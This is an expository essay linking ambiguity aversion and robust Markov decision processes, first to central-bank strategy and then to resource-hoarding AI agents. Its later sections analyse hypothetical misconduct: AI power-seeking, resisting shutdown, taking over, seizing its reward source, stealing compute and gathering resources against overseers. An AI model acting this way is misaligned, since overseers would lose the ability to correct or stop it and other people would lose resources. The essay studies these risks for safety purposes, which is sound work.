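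Christopher Sims objects to maxmin itself because it violates the sure-thing principle, as people's choices in Ellsberg's bets often do too. He would have the bank choose probabilities and minimise its average loss under them. Barlevy considers the objection a matter of taste and cites Ellsberg's findings in support.

Sims does see a use for robust rules, because the bank can work out which beliefs would justify the rule and ask whether it could hold them. In the persistence example, a bank that minimised its average loss would choose 0.5y only if it were certain that ρ was 1. Few central bankers would be that certain about every shock, but they might be about one that had already lasted longer than they expected.

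### The strategy reviews of 2025

The Federal Reserve and the ECB both revised their strategies in 2025. Both wanted a robust strategy, by which they meant one that works in many different conditions, but neither adopted a maxmin rule.

The Federal Reserve designed its previous strategy, in 2020, for a world of low inflation and interest rates near zero, but inflation surged soon afterwards. Leduc, Paulson and colleagues (2025) write in *A Roadmap for the Federal Reserve's 2025 Review of Its Monetary Policy Framework* that a key aim of the new review was to find elements of strategy that are robust to a broad range of conditions. Staff found, for example, that making up for past low inflation helps when interest rates cannot fall further. The advantage largely disappears if the bank gives clear guidance about future rates, and shrinks when rates are less likely to reach their lower limit.

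The ECB's strategy gives reasons for both stronger and weaker action. The strategy statement from the ECB (2025) calls for "appropriately forceful or persistent" action when inflation is far above or below the 2% target for a sustained period. The 2021 version called for especially forceful action only when interest rates were near their lower limit. As in the persistence example, the bank fears that high or low inflation will last if people come to expect it. An accompanying overview from the ECB (2025) adds that early action may be necessary because such expectations are very costly to reverse.

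The same overview says the bank may ignore temporary shocks if people still expect inflation to return to target. It also says the bank should consider how uncertain it is about its tools' effects and side effects, which allows for Brainard's kind of caution.

In *Strategy assessment*, a speech on the ECB's new strategy, ECB president Lagarde (2025) defends using scenarios alongside the main forecast. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the ECB's main forecast put inflation that year at around 5%, while its war scenario put it above 7%. Actual inflation was over 8%. An adverse scenario can therefore be closer to the truth than the main forecast, though this is only one case, and Lagarde chose it with hindsight.

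The ECB's *Meeting of 25 June 2025* (2025) records a view among Governing Council members that the bank had begun raising rates too late and then had to raise them very sharply. On this view, it should have started earlier and moved more gradually. Members also wanted to be able to change course quickly, but only after major changes in the economy, so that policy would not seem overly activist.

The ECB's 2% inflation target is also something like a reserve. Aiming for 2% instead of zero keeps interest rates higher in normal times, which gives the bank more room to cut them in a slump.

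## A cautious AI agent that can hold a reserve

An AI agent on a long task has much the same problem as a household or a bank. It may run short of computing time, money or access to a service, and it can set some aside before it starts.

AI researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states an agent can be in and the actions it can take. For each state and action, it gives a reward and the probabilities of the next state. A robust MDP replaces each of these probability distributions with a set of distributions, and the agent judges its plan by the worst ones. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, shows that under certain conditions the value of a state s is

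V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[ r(s, a, s′) + λV(s′) ].

Here a is the action, s′ is the next state, P(s, a) is the set of possible distributions for s′, r is the reward and λ is the discount factor. The formula applies maxmin expected utility one step at a time. Iyengar drew on the work of Gilboa and Schmeidler and of Hansen and Sargent. At about the same time, Nilim and El Ghaoui developed a version that minimises costs in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and showed that solving it takes little more computation than solving an ordinary MDP.

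The economic quantities have these counterparts:

| In a saving problem | In the agent's problem |
|---|---|
| Wealth | Units in reserve, which are part of the state |
| Income | Supplies that arrive while the agent works |
| Interest | What a stored unit gains or loses in value before use |
| Patience | The discount factor and the number of steps left |
| Borrowing | Getting supplies or help after a shortage begins |

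### Ten steps and an unreliable supply

Suppose a task has ten steps, and each step needs a delivery of one unit of some supply. Each delivery fails with probability f, and the agent then uses a unit from its reserve instead. If a delivery fails when the reserve is empty, the whole task fails and the agent loses 100 points. The agent must stock its reserve before it starts, losing 2 points for each unit, and leftover units are worthless. Points measure utility, so they already include any risk aversion the agent has.

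With k units in reserve, the expected cost is 2k plus 100 times the chance of more than k failures in ten steps:

| Units in reserve | f = 0.05 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1 | 65.1 | 97.2 |
| 1 | 10.6 | 28.4 | 87.1 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 65.7 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 41.0 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| 7 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.2 |

An ordinary agent that assumes f is 0.1 buys three units. A maxmin agent that knows only that f is between 0.05 and 0.3 plans for 0.3 and buys six. This caution raises its expected cost from 7.3 to 12.0 if f is really 0.1, but lowers it from 41.0 to 13.1 if f is 0.3.

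The robust MDP gives the same answer by working backwards. Its states are the number of steps left, n, and the number of units in reserve, k. The worst-case loss from a state is

v(n, k) = max over f of [ f × v(n − 1, k − 1) + (1 − f) × v(n − 1, k) ],

with a loss of 100 if a delivery fails when the reserve is empty, and zero once the task is done. With one step left and no reserve, the loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30. With two steps left and one unit, it is 0.3 × 30 = 9, because the agent is safe if the first delivery arrives. With ten steps left and six units, it is 1.06, and adding the price of the units gives 13.1.

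Ambiguity aversion accounts for only one of the maxmin agent's three extra units. An ordinary agent that gave equal weight to f = 0.05 and f = 0.3 would expect a failure rate of 0.175. If it knew the rate was 0.175, it would buy four units. Because it doesn't know which rate applies, it assigns a higher probability to many failures and buys five. The maxmin agent buys a sixth because it is averse to ambiguity. A large reserve is therefore weak evidence that an agent is averse to ambiguity.

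The maxmin agent also holds twice as much as the ordinary one if the task has five steps (four units versus two) or twenty (ten versus five). Even if f could be as high as 1, the maxmin agent would buy only ten units for the ten-step task, since it cannot use more.

### Worst cases that stay the same and worst cases that change

In this example, it doesn't matter whether f is the same at every step or can change, because 0.3 is the worst value at every step whatever the agent does. It can matter a lot when the agent could learn something useful along the way.

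Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. We can adapt the example to the ten-step task by giving the agent two suppliers, one that always delivers and one that never does. The agent does not know which is which. The reserve it needs depends on what the worst case is allowed to do:

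| When the bad supplier can change | Best reserve | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 2.0 |
| At each step, before the agent chooses | 8 | 17.1 |
| At each step, after the agent chooses | 10 | 20.0 |

If the same supplier is always bad, the agent tries one at random. If the delivery fails, it uses its single spare unit and switches permanently to the other supplier. If the bad supplier can change before each choice, the agent can't learn anything from past deliveries, so it can do no better than pick at random each time and expect half the deliveries to fail. If the bad supplier can change after the agent chooses, every delivery may fail. The agent then plans as though both suppliers were bad, although it knows one is good. The traders who each feared being last in the queue made a similar mistake as a group.

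Fixing the worst case at the start does not always help. Suppose the two suppliers' failure rates never change and add up to one, but each could be anything from zero to one. In the worst case both rates are one half, so neither supplier is better and the agent has nothing to learn by comparing them. It again needs eight units.

An uncertainty set is called rectangular if the worst case in one situation places no limit on the worst case in another. Iyengar uses Ellsberg's urn to show that this can give strange results. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green, and between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue. Someone draws a ball, tells the agent whether it is green, and reveals its exact colour later. Suppose the agent has bet on red. Before it learns whether the ball is green, its worst case is 15 blue balls and 45 green ones, which gives a 50% chance that the ball is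 not green. If it then learns that the ball is not green, its worst case is 45 blue balls, which gives a 40% chance that the ball is red. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance of red, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

Whether such a set is reasonable depends partly on how quickly conditions change. Iyengar suggests it may suit road traffic, where delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction. It suits a data network less well, because messages can pass through the same point many times before conditions change.

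Designers have a practical reason to use rectangular sets anyway. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that they are the only sets that in general let us solve the problem one step at a time. For other sets, even how badly a given plan could turn out can be too hard to compute, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a 2024 survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues. An agent may therefore hold a large reserve because its designers chose a set that was easy to compute with.

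### How wide the set should be

Assuming that every step is as bad as possible may be too pessimistic, even without two suppliers. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, 2012) notes that the unknown numbers in a problem rarely all take their worst values together, and proposes limiting how many can depart from their estimates. Suppose f is normally 0.1 but could rise to 0.3 in a limited number of the ten steps. The maxmin agent then buys three units if one step can be bad, four if two can, five if five can, and six if all ten can.

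The shape of the uncertainty set can change a plan's worst-case reward. In a numerical comparison in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the same plan had a worst-case reward of 31.5 when the worst case could be chosen separately for each state, and 35.6 under a different kind of set that linked the states.

Designers can also base the set on data. Iyengar, like Nilim and El Ghaoui, uses relative entropy to exclude probabilities that past observations make too unlikely. The table applies Iyengar's formula, at a 95% confidence level, to an agent that has seen 10% of deliveries fail.

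| Past deliveries observed | Highest f in the set | Units bought |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 3 |

After 1,000 deliveries, the maxmin agent holds no more in reserve than the ordinary one. Using data to limit doubt in this way is the same idea as using detection error probabilities, and it works only if the deliveries the agent has seen are a good guide to the ones it will need. An agent starting an unfamiliar kind of task may have plenty of data and still not know f.

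Nilim and El Ghaoui estimate their sets as though the probabilities never change, but let the worst case change at each step because that problem is easier to solve. This can overstate the worst-case loss on a short task. They show that the gap disappears as a discounted task gets longer.

### Changing one feature at a time

In the following table, the ordinary agent takes f to be 0.1, and the maxmin agent considers any f from 0.05 to 0.3.

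| Change to the ten-step task | Ordinary agent's reserve | Maxmin agent's reserve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 |
| Each step counts 20% less than the one before | 2 | 5 |
| Replacements available during the task for 5 points each | 1 | 3 |
| Each unit costs 25 points instead of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The whole reserve may be useless | 3 | 0 |
| The agent can hand the task back for 10 points | 3 | 0 |

Being able to buy replacements later works like being able to borrow. The agent no longer risks losing 100 points, so it holds a reserve only to avoid the higher price. If replacements cost 2 points, the same as units bought in advance, neither agent would hold a reserve.

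As the price of a unit rises, the maxmin agent stops buying before the ordinary agent does. When f is 0.1, the first unit lowers the expected loss by 39 points, because it often turns a failed task into a successful one. When f is 0.3, it lowers the expected loss by only 12 points, because the agent will probably need several more. At any price between about 21 and 39 points, the ordinary agent buys one unit and the maxmin agent buys none. The maxmin agent also buys none if it knows only that the price is between 2 and 25 points.

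The spare units might also not work. If they are useless in the worst case, each one adds 2 points to an expected loss of 97.2, so the maxmin agent buys none. This is an extreme form of the homeowner's doubt about her insurer. An ordinary agent that considers it equally likely that the units will work or be useless still buys three. If the maxmin agent thinks the chance that the units are useless is at most 80%, it still buys five, because 2 points per unit is small compared with the loss they might prevent. It buys none only if the chance could be above about 90%.

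### Handing the task back

Suppose that, before buying anything, the agent can hand the task back to the person who set it and lose 10 points. The ordinary agent expects to lose about 7.3 points if it goes ahead, so it buys its three units and starts. The maxmin agent's worst-case loss is about 13.1 points even with the best reserve, so it hands the task back and buys nothing.

An ordinary agent that can hand the task back at any point needs only two units, because it can stop when they run out. The maxmin agent still hands the task back at once if doing so loses 10 points. If handing back loses 12 points, the maxmin agent does so immediately when the start is its only chance. When it can hand the task back at any point, it buys five units and begins, with a worst-case loss of 11.2 points. Being able to stop later can therefore lead a cautious agent to buy more units, because starting the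 task becomes less dangerous.

The agent must also know how many points it loses by handing back. If the loss could be anything from 5 to 15 points, the maxmin agent plans for 15, so it prefers to go ahead with six units in reserve.

Iyengar tested robust agents on a similar choice. In randomly generated problems, an agent could stop and collect a reward or pay to continue, and it had to estimate the probabilities from data. With 95% confidence sets around the estimates, the robust plan earned about 15% less expected reward than the ordinary plan if the estimates were right, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as large. Iyengar suggests that the two plans differed in only a few critical states. A robust agent that usually behaves like an ordinary one may therefore act quite differently when deciding whether to continue.

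### Tasks with no end

Ten units are always enough for a ten-step task, but no fixed reserve is enough for a task that never ends. Suppose the agent can buy units only at the start, and the task continues until a delivery fails with the reserve empty. A reserve can then only postpone the loss. The best reserve depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor per step | Ordinary agent | Maxmin agent |
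|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.995 | 17 | 0 |

Each unit postpones the loss by about ten steps if f is 0.1, but by only about three if f is 0.3. A very patient agent gains little from a three-step delay, so it buys no units when it plans for f = 0.3. Greater patience therefore raises the ordinary agent's reserve throughout the table, while the maxmin agent's reserve rises and then falls to zero.

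This result depends on the agent not being able to refill its reserve. An agent that could buy more units at any time could keep going for as long as supplies lasted.

### Conditions for accumulation

We can now compare the two agents more generally. Let L(k, p) be the expected loss, leaving out the price of the reserve, when the agent holds k units and the probabilities are p. Another unit is then worth

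L(k, p) − L(k + 1, p).

An ordinary agent compares this value with the price of a unit under its best estimate of p. When the same p is worst for every size of reserve, as it is in the ten-step task, a maxmin agent does the same under that worst case. Caution leads an agent to accumulate more under these conditions:

- **Extra units are worth more in the worst case.** A bigger expected loss is not enough, as the examples with expensive units and endless tasks show. Household saving has a similar requirement.
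- **The reserve itself is reliable.** The agent must expect it to work often enough, even in the worst case, to justify its price.
- **The agent has to acquire it early.** If it can count on getting supplies later for about the same price, it has no reason to store them.
- **It has no cheaper way out.** Handing the task back, asking for help or choosing a smaller task will replace the reserve if its worst-case cost is lower.
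- **The doubt remains.** An agent that narrows its set as it gathers relevant data will need a smaller reserve for its next task.

Designers control several of these conditions directly. They can charge the agent for resources, supply resources when it needs them, or give it an easy and dependable way to hand a task back. They have less control over whether its data stays relevant when it starts a new kind of task.

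## How well the economic results predict AI behaviour

In the ten-step task, distrust of the failure rate led an agent to buy more spare units, but only under certain conditions. Many AI researchers expect capable agents to gather resources whether or not they distrust their models of the world, because resources help with almost any goal. The economic results are useful only if such distrust changes the behaviour this argument predicts.

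### The general argument for acquiring resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several tendencies that advanced AI systems would have unless their designers counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also try to acquire energy, matter and computing power, and would have no particular reason to care whom it hurt in the process.

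Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a related result for Markov decision processes in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They measure an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there on average across many possible reward functions. In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the right or the left, or shut down permanently. On the right it can stay in either of two final states, while on the left it can stay in only one but can visit another on alternate steps. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has power of 0.67 on the right, 0.58 on the left and 0.50 after shutting down.

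The proof works by swapping rewards between states. For every reward function that makes the smaller set of options better, a swap produces one that makes the larger set better, so the smaller set can't be better under more reward functions than the larger set. In the example, shutting down is best for only about 24% of reward functions.

The theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the theorems support this conjecture. Money would help people achieve many goals, but it does not follow that they would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. Designers also do not choose an agent's rewards by shuffling them at random.

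Thorstad also shows that the counting argument is sensitive to how we describe the options. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed region of harmless states where the agent can, for example, count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, entering it is best for about 76% of reward functions. A sensible agent would probably see little difference between Dreamland and shutting down. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

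Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the general argument that they will. Power is useful for most goals, but we often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The argument predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power.

### What doubt adds to the argument

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to end up maximising expected utility, because others can exploit an agent that does not. An agent that maximises expected utility has no ambiguity aversion, though it may still hold extra reserves when it is unsure of the odds, as the ordinary agent did in the ten-step task. Tarsney also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but does not accept that optimisation must make them do so. If Omohundro is right, ambiguity aversion matters only for agents that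 do not yet maximise expected utility, or whose designers have made the aversion last.

Turner and colleagues' agent knows its rewards and the odds of every move. Only an outside observer trying to predict its behaviour is uncertain about the rewards. We can extend their example by making the agent uncertain too. In one version, an attempt to enter either room succeeds with a chance between 0.5 and 1, and failure leaves the agent with nothing. In another, the rooms are reliable but the agent receives the reward for shutting down only with a chance between 0.5 and 1, perhaps because the reward depends on a person's promise to finish its task and the agent doubts the promise. The table shows how often shutting down is best for each type of agent if an ordinary agent plans for a chance of 0.75 and a maxmin agent for 0.5.

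| What the agent doubts | Ordinary agent | Maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 24% |
| Whether it can enter a room | 43% | 62% |
| Whether shutting down brings its reward | 9% | 2% |

Ambiguity aversion can therefore make an agent more or less likely to keep its options open. The agent avoids whichever choice it trusts less, as the farmer with doubtful insurance did.

### An agent that asks for help

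In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent whose uncertainty is meant to prevent drastic actions. The agent gives each possible model of the world a probability and updates it as data arrive. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones, stopping once their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models.

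Suppose the agent is considering whether to buy a very large block of computing time, which nobody has done before. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and it has three models:

| Model | Probability | Value if it buys | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying helps a lot | 80% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Buying helps a little | 15% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Buying leads to disaster | 5% | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent keeps only the top two models and buys if β is 0.9, but keeps all three and does not buy if β is 0.97.

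An agent this cautious would learn little on its own, so it can let a mentor choose for it. At each step, it draws a model of the world and a guess about the mentor's policy at random from its beliefs. It defers if, according to that draw, the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. In the example with β = 0.97, if the agent is sure that the mentor would buy and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it defers about 18% of the time. It also defers whenever its worst case is zero whatever it does.

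Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For each such event, the agent has a model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before the event cannot count against this model.

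If the agent initially gives the true model probability w, and gives its disastrous twin c times that probability, the chance of a failure is at most (1 − β)/(cw). With w = 1% and c = 10%, β must be at least 0.99999 to keep this bound to 1%. The proof also assumes that the agent considers the true model. Cohen and Hutter say the full agent is too demanding to compute except with very simple sets of models.

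The guarantee covers many kinds of resource acquisition, since "holding more than 1,000 units" can be an event that has never happened. But once the mentor has held that many, the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from doing the same, so a pessimistic agent whose mentor routinely builds up large reserves could build them too.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the same idea applies to an agent that might seize control of the source of its reward, such as the keyboard on which an operator enters scores. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from trying this to see whether it works. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would also consider a model in which only the operators' satisfaction counts, so it would expect little reward from the attempt.

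### Paying an AI to accept less

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs to be averse to risk instead of ambiguity. They suggest that developers aim for the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth. They hope that even an AI with bad goals would then prefer a modest, fairly safe payment to a risky attempt to take over.

Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 per dollar has a 50% chance of gaining enormous wealth if it rebels, and otherwise gets nothing. If it cooperates, it has a 51% chance of receiving the payment that humans have promised. A payment of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. A risk-neutral AI would demand a large share of everything it could seize.

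Thornley and MacAskill treat these chances as known. If they are ambiguous, maxmin can make the deal much easier or impossible:

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that humans pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 30% to 70% | 51% | $89 |
| 50% | 31% to 71% | No payment is enough |

Ambiguity aversion therefore makes an AI easier to pay off only if the AI trusts the payment more than its own chances of taking over. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a long public record of honouring such deals, which would also give the AI more reason to trust the payment.

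Their proposal has limits even when the odds are known. An AI that is almost certain to win will still rebel, and one that is too risk averse may steal $10 if it is nearly sure of getting away with it rather than wait for a larger but less certain payment. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen likewise warns that satisfying an AI's modest wants does not remove the danger once AIs are vastly more powerful than people.

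This utility function also has convex marginal utility, so it can create an ordinary precautionary motive to save. If an AI applied it to spending in two periods, and its income next period could be $50 higher or lower with equal odds, it would save about $6. Thornley and MacAskill apply it to total wealth, including future payments, so their AI would not necessarily save for this reason.

### How language models respond to uncertainty

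Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked language models to choose between sure amounts and gambles with known, even odds. Successive OpenAI models moved towards risk neutrality. When offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, a risk-neutral model would be indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10 tokens. GPT-4.1 was indifferent at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as neutral because the test used whole-token steps.

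Larger stakes made most of the leading models more cautious. The table shows roughly how much of a gamble's average value each model would give up to avoid the risk.

| Model | Average value of $10 | Average value of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

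In another test, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that their tokens would determine how many extra processor cores they received for future tasks. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious when the cores were for themselves, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not change its behaviour. The test shows how models gamble with computing power they are offered, but not whether they would try to get more.

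Unknown odds may affect language models' choices more than known ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested language models on a version of Ellsberg's two-urn choice. Most models almost always chose the known odds, far more often than people typically do. The models included Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B, which are much smaller than the leading systems.

A model could choose known odds every time even if it would give up almost nothing to get them, so the result does not measure how strong the aversion is. Ellsberg's urns also appear in many textbooks, and a model may have learned the typical answer without learning to act on it elsewhere. In the test, steering some models towards sadness made them less averse to the unknown urn, so the preference is not entirely fixed.

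Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, come closer to testing how cautious training affects a model's tendency to seek resources. They wrote short descriptions of an agent with the utility function that Thornley and MacAskill recommend, then trained four open models to act like that agent. On questions in a different format, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original format. On the two Gemma models, direct training worked at least as well as character training.

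The training hardly changed the models' stated interest in wealth and only modestly changed their stated interest in power. All four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards. If this carried over to real tasks, it would discourage them from building reserves, because an agent that cares less about later steps has less reason to prepare for them. But the evidence comes from answers to questions, and the training concerned risk, not ambiguity.

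It is also unclear how far such training would carry over to much larger stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* trained Qwen3-8B on small gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. According to Dhoot and colleagues, earlier work of this kind found that the risk aversion carries over only partially.

A shortage can also change an agent's apparent attitude to risk. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) find that having to keep enough resources to survive can make agents risk averse or risk seeking. Suppose an agent needs three units to continue. If it has two, it should accept an even bet of one unit, since it will otherwise have to stop, but if it has three, it should refuse the same bet. An observer who sees only one of these choices could easily misjudge the agent's preferences.

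None of these experiments directly tests whether knowing less about the odds makes an AI accumulate resources. A direct test would give agents a reserve to manage and vary only how much they know about the odds.

### Does an AI have a stable objective and a limit to its needs?

The best case for applying the economic results to AI is that the mathematics does not depend on who makes the decision. An agent that solves a robust MDP may fit the theory better than a household does. People in saving experiments typically looked only four or five periods ahead, whereas a computer can solve a short task exactly by working backwards from the last step.

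This case is much weaker for a language model, which may not have a stable objective. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's valuation of the 20-token gamble changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether they presented the sure amounts together or separately, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not change. They suspect that newer models are more consistent because the models increasingly just calculate the expected value. If so, newer models may stay consistent only when the problem looks like a calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol's growing caution at high stakes also suggests that expected value is not the only rule they follow.

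The ten-step task also differs from the general argument because it limits how much the agent can need. However pessimistic the agent is, it never seeks more than ten units. Omohundro's chess robot can always use more, so doubt can raise its demand much further, as it did for the government that did not know how much output it might lose in a crisis.

A bounded utility function only partly solves this problem. At $394, Thornley and MacAskill's AI already has about 98% of the highest utility it could get from wealth. If it has a 51% chance of receiving that sum, raising the chance to 52% is worth about as much to it as an unlimited increase in the payment. It therefore has little reason to seek a larger payment (self-insurance, in the homeowner's case) but a strong reason to make payment more likely (self-protection), and it may spend heavily on doing so. Whether this is dangerous depends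 on how it can make payment more likely. It could do its job well, or it could try to gain control over the people who pay it.

### Other people's resources and human oversight

A household usually saves out of what it earns. An AI agent might buy its reserve, but it might also take computing time or money from others. Suppose the ten-step agent can buy a unit for 2 points or take one for nothing. If it takes one, it has between a 0 and 3% chance of being caught, and it loses 100 points if it is. An ordinary agent that plans for 1.5% expects to lose 1.5 points, so it takes the unit. A maxmin agent plans for 3% and expects to lose 3 points, so it buys the unit. Ambiguity aversion protects other people in this case, but only because the agent is more certain of what happens if it buys than if it steals. If the seller might not deliver, the maxmin agent could prefer to steal.

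Even agents that pay for everything can leave too little for others. If many of them share the same computers and each prepares to be last in the queue, together they may reserve more than the whole group could ever need, as the traders did in a liquidity crisis.

The most serious difference between an AI and a household may be that people can stop or correct the AI. In Turner and colleagues' account, shutting down removes an agent's options, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. A cautious agent with such a reward function might gather resources to protect itself from its overseers. Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, has human help as a safeguard, because it can rely on a human mentor when it expects a poor result in its own worst case.

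Which of these an agent resembles depends partly on how dependable it expects its overseers to be. Asian governments that doubted the IMF would rescue them built up their own reserves. An AI that expects its overseers to help when it runs short, and to treat its task sensibly if they stop it, has less reason to hold its own resources. But reliable oversight cannot help much if the agent's goal conflicts with what the overseers want, because the agent then does worse when they do their job well.

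### Who decides what the agent doubts?

The designers of a robust MDP know its uncertainty set, so they can calculate in advance how large a reserve the agent will hold. Nobody specifies such a set for a language model. Any aversion to ambiguity probably comes from its training, and its designers can discover it only by testing. The strongest reason not to apply the economic predictions to today's language models is that we would have to guess both the range of probabilities a model treats as plausible and how strongly it avoids ambiguity.

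Cohen and Hutter also point out that designers of a robust MDP who want a narrow set of possible transition probabilities must know the probability of every transition reasonably well, including transitions into the states they want the agent to avoid. Cohen and Hutter's own agent derives its set from experience and can be cautious about disasters it has never observed.

As that agent gathers data, its remaining models' predictions converge for the actions it usually takes, but they can still differ for actions nobody has tried. Such an agent could become less cautious about everyday supplies while remaining unwilling to acquire resources on an unprecedented scale or by an unprecedented method.
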